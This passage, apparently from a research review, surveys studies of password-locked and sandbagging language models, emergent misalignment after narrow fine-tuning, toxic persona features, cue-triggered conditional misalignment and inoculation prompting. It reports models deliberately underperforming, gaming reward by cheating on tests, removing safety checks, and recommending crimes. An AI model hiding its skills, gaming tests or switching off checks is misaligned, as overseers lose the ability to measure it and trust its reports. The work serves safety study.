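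These are illustrations, and the measure depends on the training method as well as the model. Early examples may also teach only the expected answer format, which can look like the release of a skill. But *Bits That Count* (2026) applied the measure to several model families, on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning, and found that releasing a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level. Developers who retrain a treated model to check whether a skill is gone could count the bits the model absorbs. If the skill returns after only a few bits, most of it was probably still there.

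Small changes to a model can also release skills that nobody has locked. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trained ordinary pretrained models but allowed only a few randomly chosen weights to change. Changing 10 to 100 weights closed up to half the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and changing thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. The results of the password experiments are therefore not merely a quirk of artificial locks. However, an attacker might still need many examples to find the right values for those few weights.

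### Locks built to hold

The 2024 locks were simple, and later researchers have tried to make stronger ones. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues added circuit breaking to the password lock, which disrupts the network whenever the password is missing. Reports conflict on how well this works. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that the combined lock resisted prompting on coding tasks but not fine-tuning. Le and colleagues rebuilt it for multiple-choice questions and found that fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% of the performance gap, compared with 90% or more on their ordinary locks. The locks were built differently and tested on different tasks, and one failed attack is only weak evidence that a skill is hard to recover.

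The rebuilt models still had the skill. With the password, their accuracy was within four percentage points of the original ceiling, and removing the disrupting component restored the ordinary lock. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) compared locks made by prompting, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and circuit breaking in three models. Editing one layer usually opened the first three kinds of lock but never the circuit-broken kind. The circuit-broken models did recover fully when the researchers inserted activity recorded while the network read the password.

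Scoring only the model's choice of answer can also overstate recovery. By that measure, Le and colleagues' edit seemed to close 89% of the gap on the circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues released. But the model's text was often incoherent, and the figure fell to 35% when only coherent answers counted.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built locks to withstand reinforcement learning. Their locked models followed a deliberate strategy for doing badly instead of imitating a weaker model. Under reinforcement learning, a version of Qwen3-14B that had learned to choose wrong answers improved from 25% to over 50% on WMDP's biology questions, but a version that had learned to choose the shortest answer did not improve. Reinforcement learning compares different attempts at the same question, and a model that follows a fixed rule may produce attempts too similar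 to learn from.

Demonstrations avoid that problem because they supply good answers directly. About 100 training steps on selected answers from a smaller model unlocked a coding skill that reinforcement learning had failed to unlock, and 10 steps unlocked a biology skill. A developer who relied on reinforcement learning alone could wrongly conclude that a model lacked a skill that a short run of ordinary fine-tuning would have brought out.

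Finke and colleagues tested password locks on the ability of a more recent model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to find flaws in computer code. The original model found 71% of a set of difficult flaws, and a lock cut this to 0.7%. After two training steps on answers from a weaker model, which itself found only about 8%, the locked model found 61%. Training unrelated to code also undid the lock. After 64 steps on ordinary chat answers, the locked model found 31% of the flaws, almost as many as a model with no lock, which the same training had reduced to 32%.

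They also trained a hardened model, partly by simulating such attacks and rewarding the model when the lock survived them. It found 3% of the flaws after the 64 steps of chat training, and no more than 14% after up to 384 steps. At 512 steps the figure reached 40%. Training on the weaker model's answers broke the lock much sooner. So hardening can multiply the training needed to recover the skill several times, at least against the kinds of attack that the defender has prepared for. The model still named the flaws in its private reasoning while leaving them out of its answers, so it had not lost the skill.

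### How far this carries over to safety training

A hazardous skill could be harder to recover from a model with a trained persona than from a password-locked one. Greenblatt and colleagues' locking data includes the strong model's best answers, so the model practices the skill even as it learns to hide it. Refusal training gives a model no such practice at producing hazardous recipes. Knowledge that a model picked up from a few scattered pages may also be incomplete, in which case an attacker has to teach it the missing parts. Recovering obscure technical knowledge would probably take more than the single demonstration that unlocked a coding model.

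Another objection is that these locks are added with a little training at the end, whereas a developer shapes the Assistant over a long post-training run. Greenblatt and colleagues tested a version of this objection on very small networks, with 18 million parameters, trained to apply a series of simple functions to numbers. Some networks learned the task first and acquired the lock later, while others trained with the lock from the start. Those locked from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock, and among the networks locked later, those trained on more locking data were harder to unlock. More thorough training therefore seems to help, but in this experiment it only raised the data needed for unlocking from a small amount to a slightly larger one. It is unknown whether the same ratio holds for a large model.

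The transfer between subjects may be weaker in a real assistant. When a model hides its mathematics and coding skills together, training it on correct mathematical answers conflicts with the lock. A commercial assistant already answers mathematics questions well, so training it on more correct answers would not obviously weaken its refusals of other requests. But Finke and colleagues' password lock was also selective, leaving performance on easy flaws intact, and unrelated chat training still removed it, much as benign data weakened safety training in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

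A persona probably withstands prompting less well than a password lock, because many different role-play prompts can move a model out of the Assistant persona, while a user is unlikely to guess an arbitrary password. This comparison is partly a guess, since Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect their models from jailbreaks. Suppression by a persona is easier to detect, however, because an auditor who gets a refusal knows that the model is withholding something, whereas a password-locked model just looks incompetent.

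Exact estimates of the effort needed to recover a hidden skill should not be carried over from one kind of training to another. Le and colleagues found that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each locked the skill through a different direction, and an edit derived from a model locked by prompting recovered almost nothing from one locked by fine-tuning. Refusal training may have yet another structure. A developer can measure recovery in its own model more directly by training a second version of the same base model without refusals and using that version's score as the ceiling, just as the experimenters use the locked model's score with the password.

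## Narrow fine-tuning that changes the persona

Further training can change a model's Assistant persona even when nobody is trying to remove its refusals or recover a hidden skill. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions that had nothing to do with code, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

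### Insecure code and its controls

Two control experiments suggest that the code alone did not cause the change. A version trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and most of the misalignment disappeared when the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. A programmer who quietly gives a client unsafe code is probably careless or malicious, whereas a teacher who supplies it for a lesson is being helpful. According to the persona selection model, training on the first kind of answer gives weight to the hypothesis that the Assistant is a bad character, and that character then answers questions on other subjects too.

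Most of the fine-tuned model's answers were still acceptable. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% of the time on 48 questions they had chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the researchers picked the eight questions afterwards because those questions brought out interesting behaviour.

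Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it much less often in open-weight models. They trained 12 of these models on secure and insecure code, and looked for a significant difference in alignment between the two versions. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion weights, showed a significant difference in both of two training runs. The misalignment came late in training. One of the two models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had learned at least 93% of the insecure coding task before the effect appeared. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. Developers can therefore often prevent the misalignment, but only by testing for it during training.

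The result from the security-course control has not replicated in every model either. When Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on each dataset, the insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%. Implied intent may explain the results mainly in larger models, or these rates may be too low to show its effect.

### Bad advice, reinforcement learning and models without safety training

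Insecure code is a fairly weak trigger for broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these areas made it broadly misaligned, and more so than insecure code did, while correct answers had no such effect. For example, after training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme or counterfeiting to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which makes it harder to screen training data.

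The researchers repeated the experiment on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request. Before fine-tuning on bad advice, this model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, mostly because of a few narrow faults such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. Afterwards, it was about as misaligned as the safety-trained version that had received the same fine-tuning. A model can evidently lack refusals without being hostile in general, so emergent misalignment involves more than the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues produced.

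Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. Wang and colleagues rewarded it for inaccurate answers in four areas. This method scores the model's answers instead of training it on bad answers written by another model. The model still became misaligned in many cases, especially in a helpful-only version. They take this as a sign that training can easily produce general misalignment, perhaps because the network already represents it. The model's written reasoning fits that idea. The original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT, while the retrained versions sometimes mentioned another character, such as a "bad boy persona".

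However, a narrow fault does not always spread this way. Models that learned to cheat on programming tests scored 0% on the researchers' main test of misalignment, but they became more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks.

### Finding a toxic persona feature

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few entries in a very large dictionary of directions. Leaving out a constant offset, each activation *h* becomes:

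$$h \approx \sum_{i \in S} a_i d_i, \qquad |S| \le 64$$

Each *d* is a feature, or direction in the dictionary, each *a* is how strongly that feature is active, and *S* is the set of active features. The dictionary had 2.1 million features, but at most 64 could be active for any one fragment of text. This limit encourages each feature to represent something fairly specific, such as sarcasm. Researchers can try to identify what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most.

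Wang and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the base model, because they expected the important representations to form in pretraining. They then compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on 44 questions designed to bring out misaligned behaviour. For each feature, they calculated:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

The bars show averages over the text of the questions. At this stage, the researchers narrowed the 2.1 million features to 1,000 candidates whose activity had risen.

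The researchers next tested whether the candidate features cause misalignment, since a rise in activity alone doesn't establish this. They steered the original model towards each feature and looked for misaligned answers. They adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent, and selected the ten features with the strongest effects. Subtracting these features from the fine-tuned models reduced the models' misalignment.

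The most powerful of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, ranked tenth by increase in activity. In pretraining text, it activated most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat logs, it also activated on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature made it answer like a comically evil villain. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

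In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, the increase in the toxic persona feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The feature was already more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model's misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could monitor such a feature as an early warning, but Wang and colleagues knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, and a different kind of misalignment might not activate it.

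Even in these experiments, a single toxic persona does not explain all the bad behaviour. Steering towards the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, whereas steering towards a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce them. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

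### The Assistant's own features weaken

Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens features that belong to the normal Assistant. A follow-up from December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most. Many of the features that could restore good behaviour related to explaining, answering questions or giving advice. The feature whose activity had fallen most was normally most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Steering its activity back up reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models, and less than 1% of answers were incoherent.

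Suppressing these features in the original model often did little to make it misaligned, but restoring them in a misaligned model made it much less misaligned. OpenAI therefore describes them as protective, and misaligned persona features such as the toxic persona as active drivers. The change resembles movement along the Assistant Axis, but it is in the weights, so it persists across conversations.

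Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open-weight models with between 7 and 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning these models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation more active, and features for refusal and the assistant's identity less active. In Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on the medical advice, restoring a single feature for claims about the assistant's role cut the share of misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%.

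Steering could also cause more misalignment than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning produced misaligned answers at most 35% of the time, but steering Gemma 3 27B towards one feature, which normally activates on requests for an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant, produced them 62% of the time. Gemma had not been trained on bad advice in that experiment, so it could already play such a character. But this was the most extreme case. Only about a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues selected could cause misalignment at all, and the most effective feature in Qwen had less effect than fine-tuning.

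### Re-alignment with benign data

Wang and colleagues found that a little benign training reversed most of the misalignment. They took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, using about 120 examples. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. The same number of steps on correct health advice lowered the rate to 0.5%, although health advice was unrelated to the insecure code that had caused the misalignment.

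It is less clear whether this removed the cause. The model re-aligned with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one re-aligned with secure code. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on a different subject may mainly suppress the spread of the bad behaviour, while training on the same subject does more to undo what the model learned. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on insecure code mixed with harmless data passed standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt was about coding.

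If re-alignment with 120 examples can restore an Assistant that behaves well on many subjects, most of what makes up that character must still have been in the network after the narrow fine-tuning. The password-lock experiments supported the same inference about hidden skills. A small amount of training seems to be enough to replace a hostile persona with a safe one, or the reverse, which is as useful to an attacker as to a developer repairing a model.

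### Whether the hostile persona existed beforehand

The sparse autoencoder results suggest that fine-tuning strengthens characters the network already contains. Nadaf tested this more directly by identifying a persona structure before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same response twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected who seemed to be speaking. Repeating this in four subject areas produced four small groups of directions that overlapped far more than chance would predict. Together they define what Nadaf calls a persona subspace.

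Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad data while removing the part of each activation that lay in this subspace:

$$h \leftarrow h - UU^{\top}h$$

The columns of *U* are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, so the second term is the part of *h* that lies inside it. The intervention reduced the share of the fine-tuned model's answers that were misaligned from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

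This is strong evidence that the structure existed before the fine-tuning and can cause misalignment, at least in this model. It doesn't mean that a developer can cleanly remove a hostile persona. With the subspace removed, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour in its training data. The intervention may have removed its ability to portray any reckless character, which would explain both results. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning instead eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the weights after fine-tuning, and none removed the disposition. In one edited model, about 97% of the structure had re-formed in the part of the network that the edit had cleared.

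The source of this structure is less certain, because Nadaf extracted it from a model that had already been through post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* suggests an earlier origin, reporting that a direction for an evil character could already be extracted from OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints, after 0.22% of pretraining. Vetter and colleagues looked for possible sources in a million web documents from a public collection, because they did not have the models' real training data. The documents that most activated the harmful features included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and sarcastic opinion pieces.

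However, fine-tuning on such documents did not reliably make a model misaligned. Even after Vetter and colleagues turned them into questions and answers, the highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. When a language model wrote new questions and answers on the same themes, the rate reached 10.4%, with less than 10% of answers incoherent. The researchers suggest that the synthetic examples may attach a character from pretraining to the assistant's role, but they could not separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of machine-written prose. Filtering stories about villains out of the data might therefore not prevent misalignment.

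The method of fine-tuning matters too. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code in two ways. Low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of additional weights, produced misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% when they trained all the weights. They also tried to protect models by steering them away from the persona direction during training on bad medical advice, but this raised misalignment from about 19% to 28% in the larger model and from about 24% to 50% in a smaller one. According to Nadaf, their explanation is that training compensates for the steering by pushing the model back toward the persona. Removing the direction had the opposite result in these experiments.

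### Disagreement about the persona account

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training data and that "evil persona" is the wrong description of it. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each of 822 test questions was from the average training prompt in the model's activation space. After training, the nearer questions tended to receive more harmful answers. The average correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that distance perfectly predicted the order of harmfulness. This relationship did not appear when they instead prompted models to adopt an evil persona.

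They also found that rewriting medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by about half on average, even though the content stayed the same. The directions associated with misalignment also differed between datasets. In one model, removing the direction found after training on insecure code made a version trained on bad medical advice more misaligned.

This counts strongly against the idea that fine-tuning installs one evil character who behaves the same everywhere. It is weaker evidence against the persona selection model, which allows context to influence which character appears. Training on bad medical advice could bring out a reckless adviser mainly when someone asks for advice. Distance may also be a proxy for other properties of the questions, such as how open-ended they are. In three of the four datasets, the questions nearest to the training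 data were also the more open-ended ones, which leave more room for a harmful answer. Li and colleagues found no such pattern for insecure code, so open-endedness cannot explain all of their results.

The new character's description of itself does not always match its behavior either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained versions of Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data, then asked each whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI system. The versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. The versions trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice always chose the aligned one, even though they also gave harmful answers. When the researchers sampled ten answers to each question, the version trained on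 security advice gave at least one harmful answer to 97% of the questions. Asking a model about its character is therefore a poor way to check whether its persona still protects against misuse.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning can also damage a network's ability to tell characters apart. They had four families of models answer a questionnaire about moral judgments as 100 different characters, repeating each question ten times. GPT-4o gave one of the two most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Across the four families, the consistency of repeated answers fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after secure code, so most of the loss was not specific to harmful data. In one large Qwen model, the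 internal representations of different characters also became less varied, mainly in the last layers.

If Costa and Vicente are right, the Assistant persona in an emergently misaligned model may be blurred as well as more hostile. Their evidence does not show how much each change contributes to harmful answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues conclude in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that the cause of emergent misalignment is still disputed, partly because each explanation is based on different models, data and training methods.

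### Hostility and hazardous skill

These results don't show that a misaligned model can do more dangerous things than before. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A suggestion to rob a bank meets that definition even if it contains nothing that would help someone rob one. Domingues and colleagues include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among the eight behaviours in their benchmark, but they score them by whether the model avoids a harmful response, which measures propensity. They track capability separately because fine-tuning can make a model incompetent in ways that a grader may mistake for misalignment.

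The best evidence here about capability is on general knowledge. Costa and Vicente gave their models 228 questions from a test covering 57 subjects and found no statistically detectable loss after training on insecure code. GPT-4o and one Qwen model scored about 2.3 percentage points lower, within the margin of error. This fits the view that fine-tuning can change the persona while leaving most of the knowledge in place. But the sample was small, and its questions were not about hazardous skills.

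A model with a hostile persona may be willing to help with a hazardous task, but its answers may still be wrong, as with a successful jailbreak. Several of these models were trained on thousands of wrong answers, and steering GPT-4o towards some of the same features made it less accurate. A persona overlay is still risky because training on an unrelated subject can weaken the persona that withholds hazardous information.

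Removing the recipe from the weights would limit that particular risk, but would not by itself keep the Assistant from turning hostile. A model can lie to its user, recommend a Ponzi scheme or switch off a safety check without any restricted knowledge. The nearest experiment, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), compared four models with different pretraining data, including one trained on data with text about AI filtered out. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets, and the models that had behaved best beforehand were not meaningfully more resistant. This is only indirect evidence about removing dangerous skills, because the filter removed discussion of AI rather than hazardous knowledge. Still, a developer who had removed the recipe would have to recheck the Assistant's behaviour after every later round of training.

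## Bad behaviour that returns when a prompt resembles the training data

Rechecking the Assistant after each round of training helps only if the check can find the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues examined three common ways of preventing or repairing emergent misalignment. They asked the treated models the usual test questions, then repeated the questions with some feature of the bad training data added. Models that looked safe on the usual questions often misbehaved on the altered ones. The researchers use the term "conditional misalignment" for broad misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a cue from training. The effect resembles a password lock, except that nobody designed it and an ordinary user could trigger the misbehaviour by accident.

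The first experiments on emergent misalignment had already found early signs of this. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, but 65% of the time when the wording of the questions evoked coding. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning shifts a model's behaviour in general and also makes some of it depend on features of the training text, such as code templates. A repair can reverse the general shift without removing that dependence.

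### Mixing in benign data

One fix is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. If training favours whichever character best predicts the answers, a large majority of good answers should favour a good character. Wang and colleagues' earlier results with mixed data suggested the same. Developers also dilute bad data unintentionally, because any harmful examples that slip into a real training set are mixed with many harmless ones.

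Dubiński and colleagues created recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixes with 10%, 20% or 30% poisonous recipes, then asked eight questions in two versions, one general and one with a maritime theme. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. But it gave them 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% of the time to one who wanted quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of the time to one planning a seafood dinner with historical figures. This fine-tuned model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness. Misalignment was easier to detect in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to the general questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

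The rates are low, and these three questions were selected from the eight. The design also favoured the effect, because no safe recipe contained fish, so nothing in the mix taught the model to behave well when fish came up. Still, the model had learned more than a rule about cooking, because none of the questions asked for a recipe.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, telling the model to answer as a Python string. With 20% insecure code in the mix, this prompt led to misaligned answers 22.3% of the time for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Without the prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mix up to 90% insecure code.

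Dilution therefore improved the test results much more than the behaviour under the coding prompt. Cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the data lowered GPT-4o's misalignment rate under that prompt only from 25.0% to 22.3%, and GPT-4.1's from 43.3% to 31.2%. On some questions, a moderate share of insecure code produced more misalignment than a large one.

The cue can be a very common request. After training on bad security advice mixed with helpful conversations, DeepSeek-V3.1 seemed aligned until it was asked to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

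### Benign training afterwards

A developer who discovers misalignment after training can try to train it away, as Wang and colleagues did with a small amount of benign data. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models that had become misaligned on insecure code and trained them on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. After the full 10,000, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. The rate was about ten times higher under the coding prompt, at 0.41%, and the misaligned answers were concentrated on two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave none.

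This is the paper's weakest result. A rate of 0.41% is about ten of the 2,400 sampled answers, so the extra training removed nearly all of the misbehaviour, with or without the cue. But the pattern also appeared in GPT-4.1 and in DeepSeek-V3.1, which still misbehaved under the coding prompt after about 43,000 benign examples.

According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap in a more realistic setting. Learning to reward hack made their models broadly misaligned. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Further training on chat-style prompts, guided by human preferences, removed the misalignment in tests that resembled those prompts. But up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models worked as agents, carrying out tasks rather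 than just answering questions.

### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the developer keeps the bad examples but precedes each with an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, then drops the instruction after training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When each example came with an instruction to always speak Spanish, the finished model answered in English, often still in capitals. An instruction describing the model as a "malicious, evil assistant" prevented most of the emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code.

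Their explanation is that the instruction makes the bad answer less surprising. Training pushes a model harder when it has predicted an answer badly, which the loss for each example measures:

$$\ell = -\log_2 p(y \mid s, x)$$

Here *x* is the request, *y* is the answer and *s* is the instruction that comes before them. Suppose a model gives a bad answer a probability of 1 in 1,000 without the instruction and 1 in 2 with it. The instruction lowers the loss from about 10 bits to 1, so training puts much less pressure on the model to behave badly in general. In terms of the persona selection model, a bad answer is weak evidence of a bad character if somebody asked for it.

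Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found some support for this explanation. In most of their tests, instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training also gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. However, wording mattered. Telling a model to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct made it much less likely to endorse wrong solutions later, but "respond as if" had far less effect.

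Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, argue that a change of context between training and testing can distort such results. A model may tie what it learns to any fixed instruction present throughout training, and then stop showing the behaviour simply because the instruction is gone. This can't explain the whole effect, because irrelevant instructions gave much less protection in both 2025 papers. But if it explains part of the effect, the behaviour should return when the instruction is restored.

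Dubiński and colleagues found that the bad behaviour also returned under instructions not used in training. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction about a malicious, evil assistant. The model later misbehaved under that instruction and under system prompts describing it as a maximally truth-seeking AI or as direct and honest. The truth-seeking and honesty prompts did not make the original model or one trained on secure code misbehave.

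The security-course control from the original experiments has a similar weakness. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code for educational purposes gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions had a classroom framing. For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3%.

### Why an opposite instruction can be a trigger

In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 models on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions in a distinctive format, with answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as his favourite composer. Without inoculation, the models said they were Hitler 31% of the time when asked their name in that format. When the researchers trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" and tested them without it, seven did so at most 1% of the time. When the researchers restored the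 prompt, the rate was close to 100%. Telling the models never to adopt any unexpected characters also brought the persona back at a substantial rate.

This probably happened because the training data never required the models to distinguish the two instructions. The Hitler answers followed an instruction about unexpected characters, and no example showed normal behaviour after an instruction to avoid them, so the words shared by both instructions were enough to predict the answers.

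Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, tested a remedy that fits this explanation, called stratified inoculation. They used the inoculation prompt for the bad examples but paired a small set of clean examples with varied prompts, including some that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt. Across six setups, this reduced the unwanted behaviour under prompts that did not request it, and it worked better than repeating the same clean examples equally often with the inoculation prompt. The models still showed the behaviour when a prompt requested it.

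The network may also represent opposite instructions in a similar way, because they concern the same subject. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tried 18 system prompts on inoculated versions of two Qwen2.5 models. They recorded the activations just before each model began its answer and compared them with the average activations for the inoculated training examples:

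$$\text{similarity}(t) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \cos\big(h(q,t),\; \mu_{\text{train}}\big)$$

Here *h*(*q*, *t*) is the activation for question *q* under system prompt *t*, μ is the training average, and *Q* is a set of questions that the researchers did not use to measure behaviour. The cosine is 1 when two activations point in the same direction.

Prompts that produced activations more similar to those during training triggered more misalignment, with a correlation of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. Text similarity was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. When the suppressed behaviour was writing in capitals, activation similarity gave correlations of at least 0.90, while text similarity gave slightly negative ones. A prompt that looks harmless can therefore be a strong trigger if it puts the network into a state close to the one it was in during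 training. However, these results come from one family of models and are correlational, since Kwon and colleagues did not alter the activations to see whether the behaviour changed.

Triggers are sometimes easier to predict. With a different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known 20th-century person might have, the Hitler persona returned only under prompts with nearly the same meaning. An instruction to be funny when roleplaying also seemed to be a trigger, but it raised the rate from 31% to 69% even in models without inoculation, so inoculation may not be the cause.

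### Making the trigger harder to reach

If an instruction used in training can bring the bad behaviour back, a developer can try training with one that nobody can type. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, added a new token to a model's vocabulary, trained it to stand for the bad behaviour, used it as the inoculation prompt, and deleted it before deployment. A Qwen model trained this way on reckless sports advice gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time when asked for such advice in English, compared with 32% after stratified inoculation.

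The method worked less well on some other behaviours and failed on sycophancy and harassment. Africa and Holmes conclude that it hides the behaviour rather than deleting it. When they used the models' weights to search for trigger text, they recovered much of the behaviour in a Gemma model and part of it in an OLMo model, but none in Qwen. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also describes a "leaky boundary" around such a token, because every related prompt in its tests increased misalignment.

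### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments trained models on answers written by another model. Inoculation prompting seems to work better in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own attempts. MacDiarmid and colleagues told their models during training that reward hacking was acceptable. Dubiński and colleagues report that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in a production reinforcement learning setup, and that Anthropic then began using the technique to train Claude. Africa and Holmes add that Anthropic used it in high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

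Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently reproduced the benefit of inoculation. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on programming problems with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating. The inoculated models learned to cheat but were about as well aligned as models that never learned to. However, they cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit in other models.

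To find out why reinforcement learning gives better results, Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. They varied the source of the answers and whether the answers included step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the percentage of answers to the usual questions that were misaligned when the inoculation prompt was used again.

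| Model | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers | Trained on another model's answers with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% | 17.0% |

Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers also stopped it from misbehaving under prompts with a similar or opposite meaning. In the educational version of the insecure code experiment, this training cut misalignment under the classroom framing from 8.0% to zero. Qwen3-32B hardly benefited from either change. The reasoning probably accounts for only part of DeepSeek's improvement, because the rate fell to 6.3% even when the researchers removed the reasoning from the same answers.

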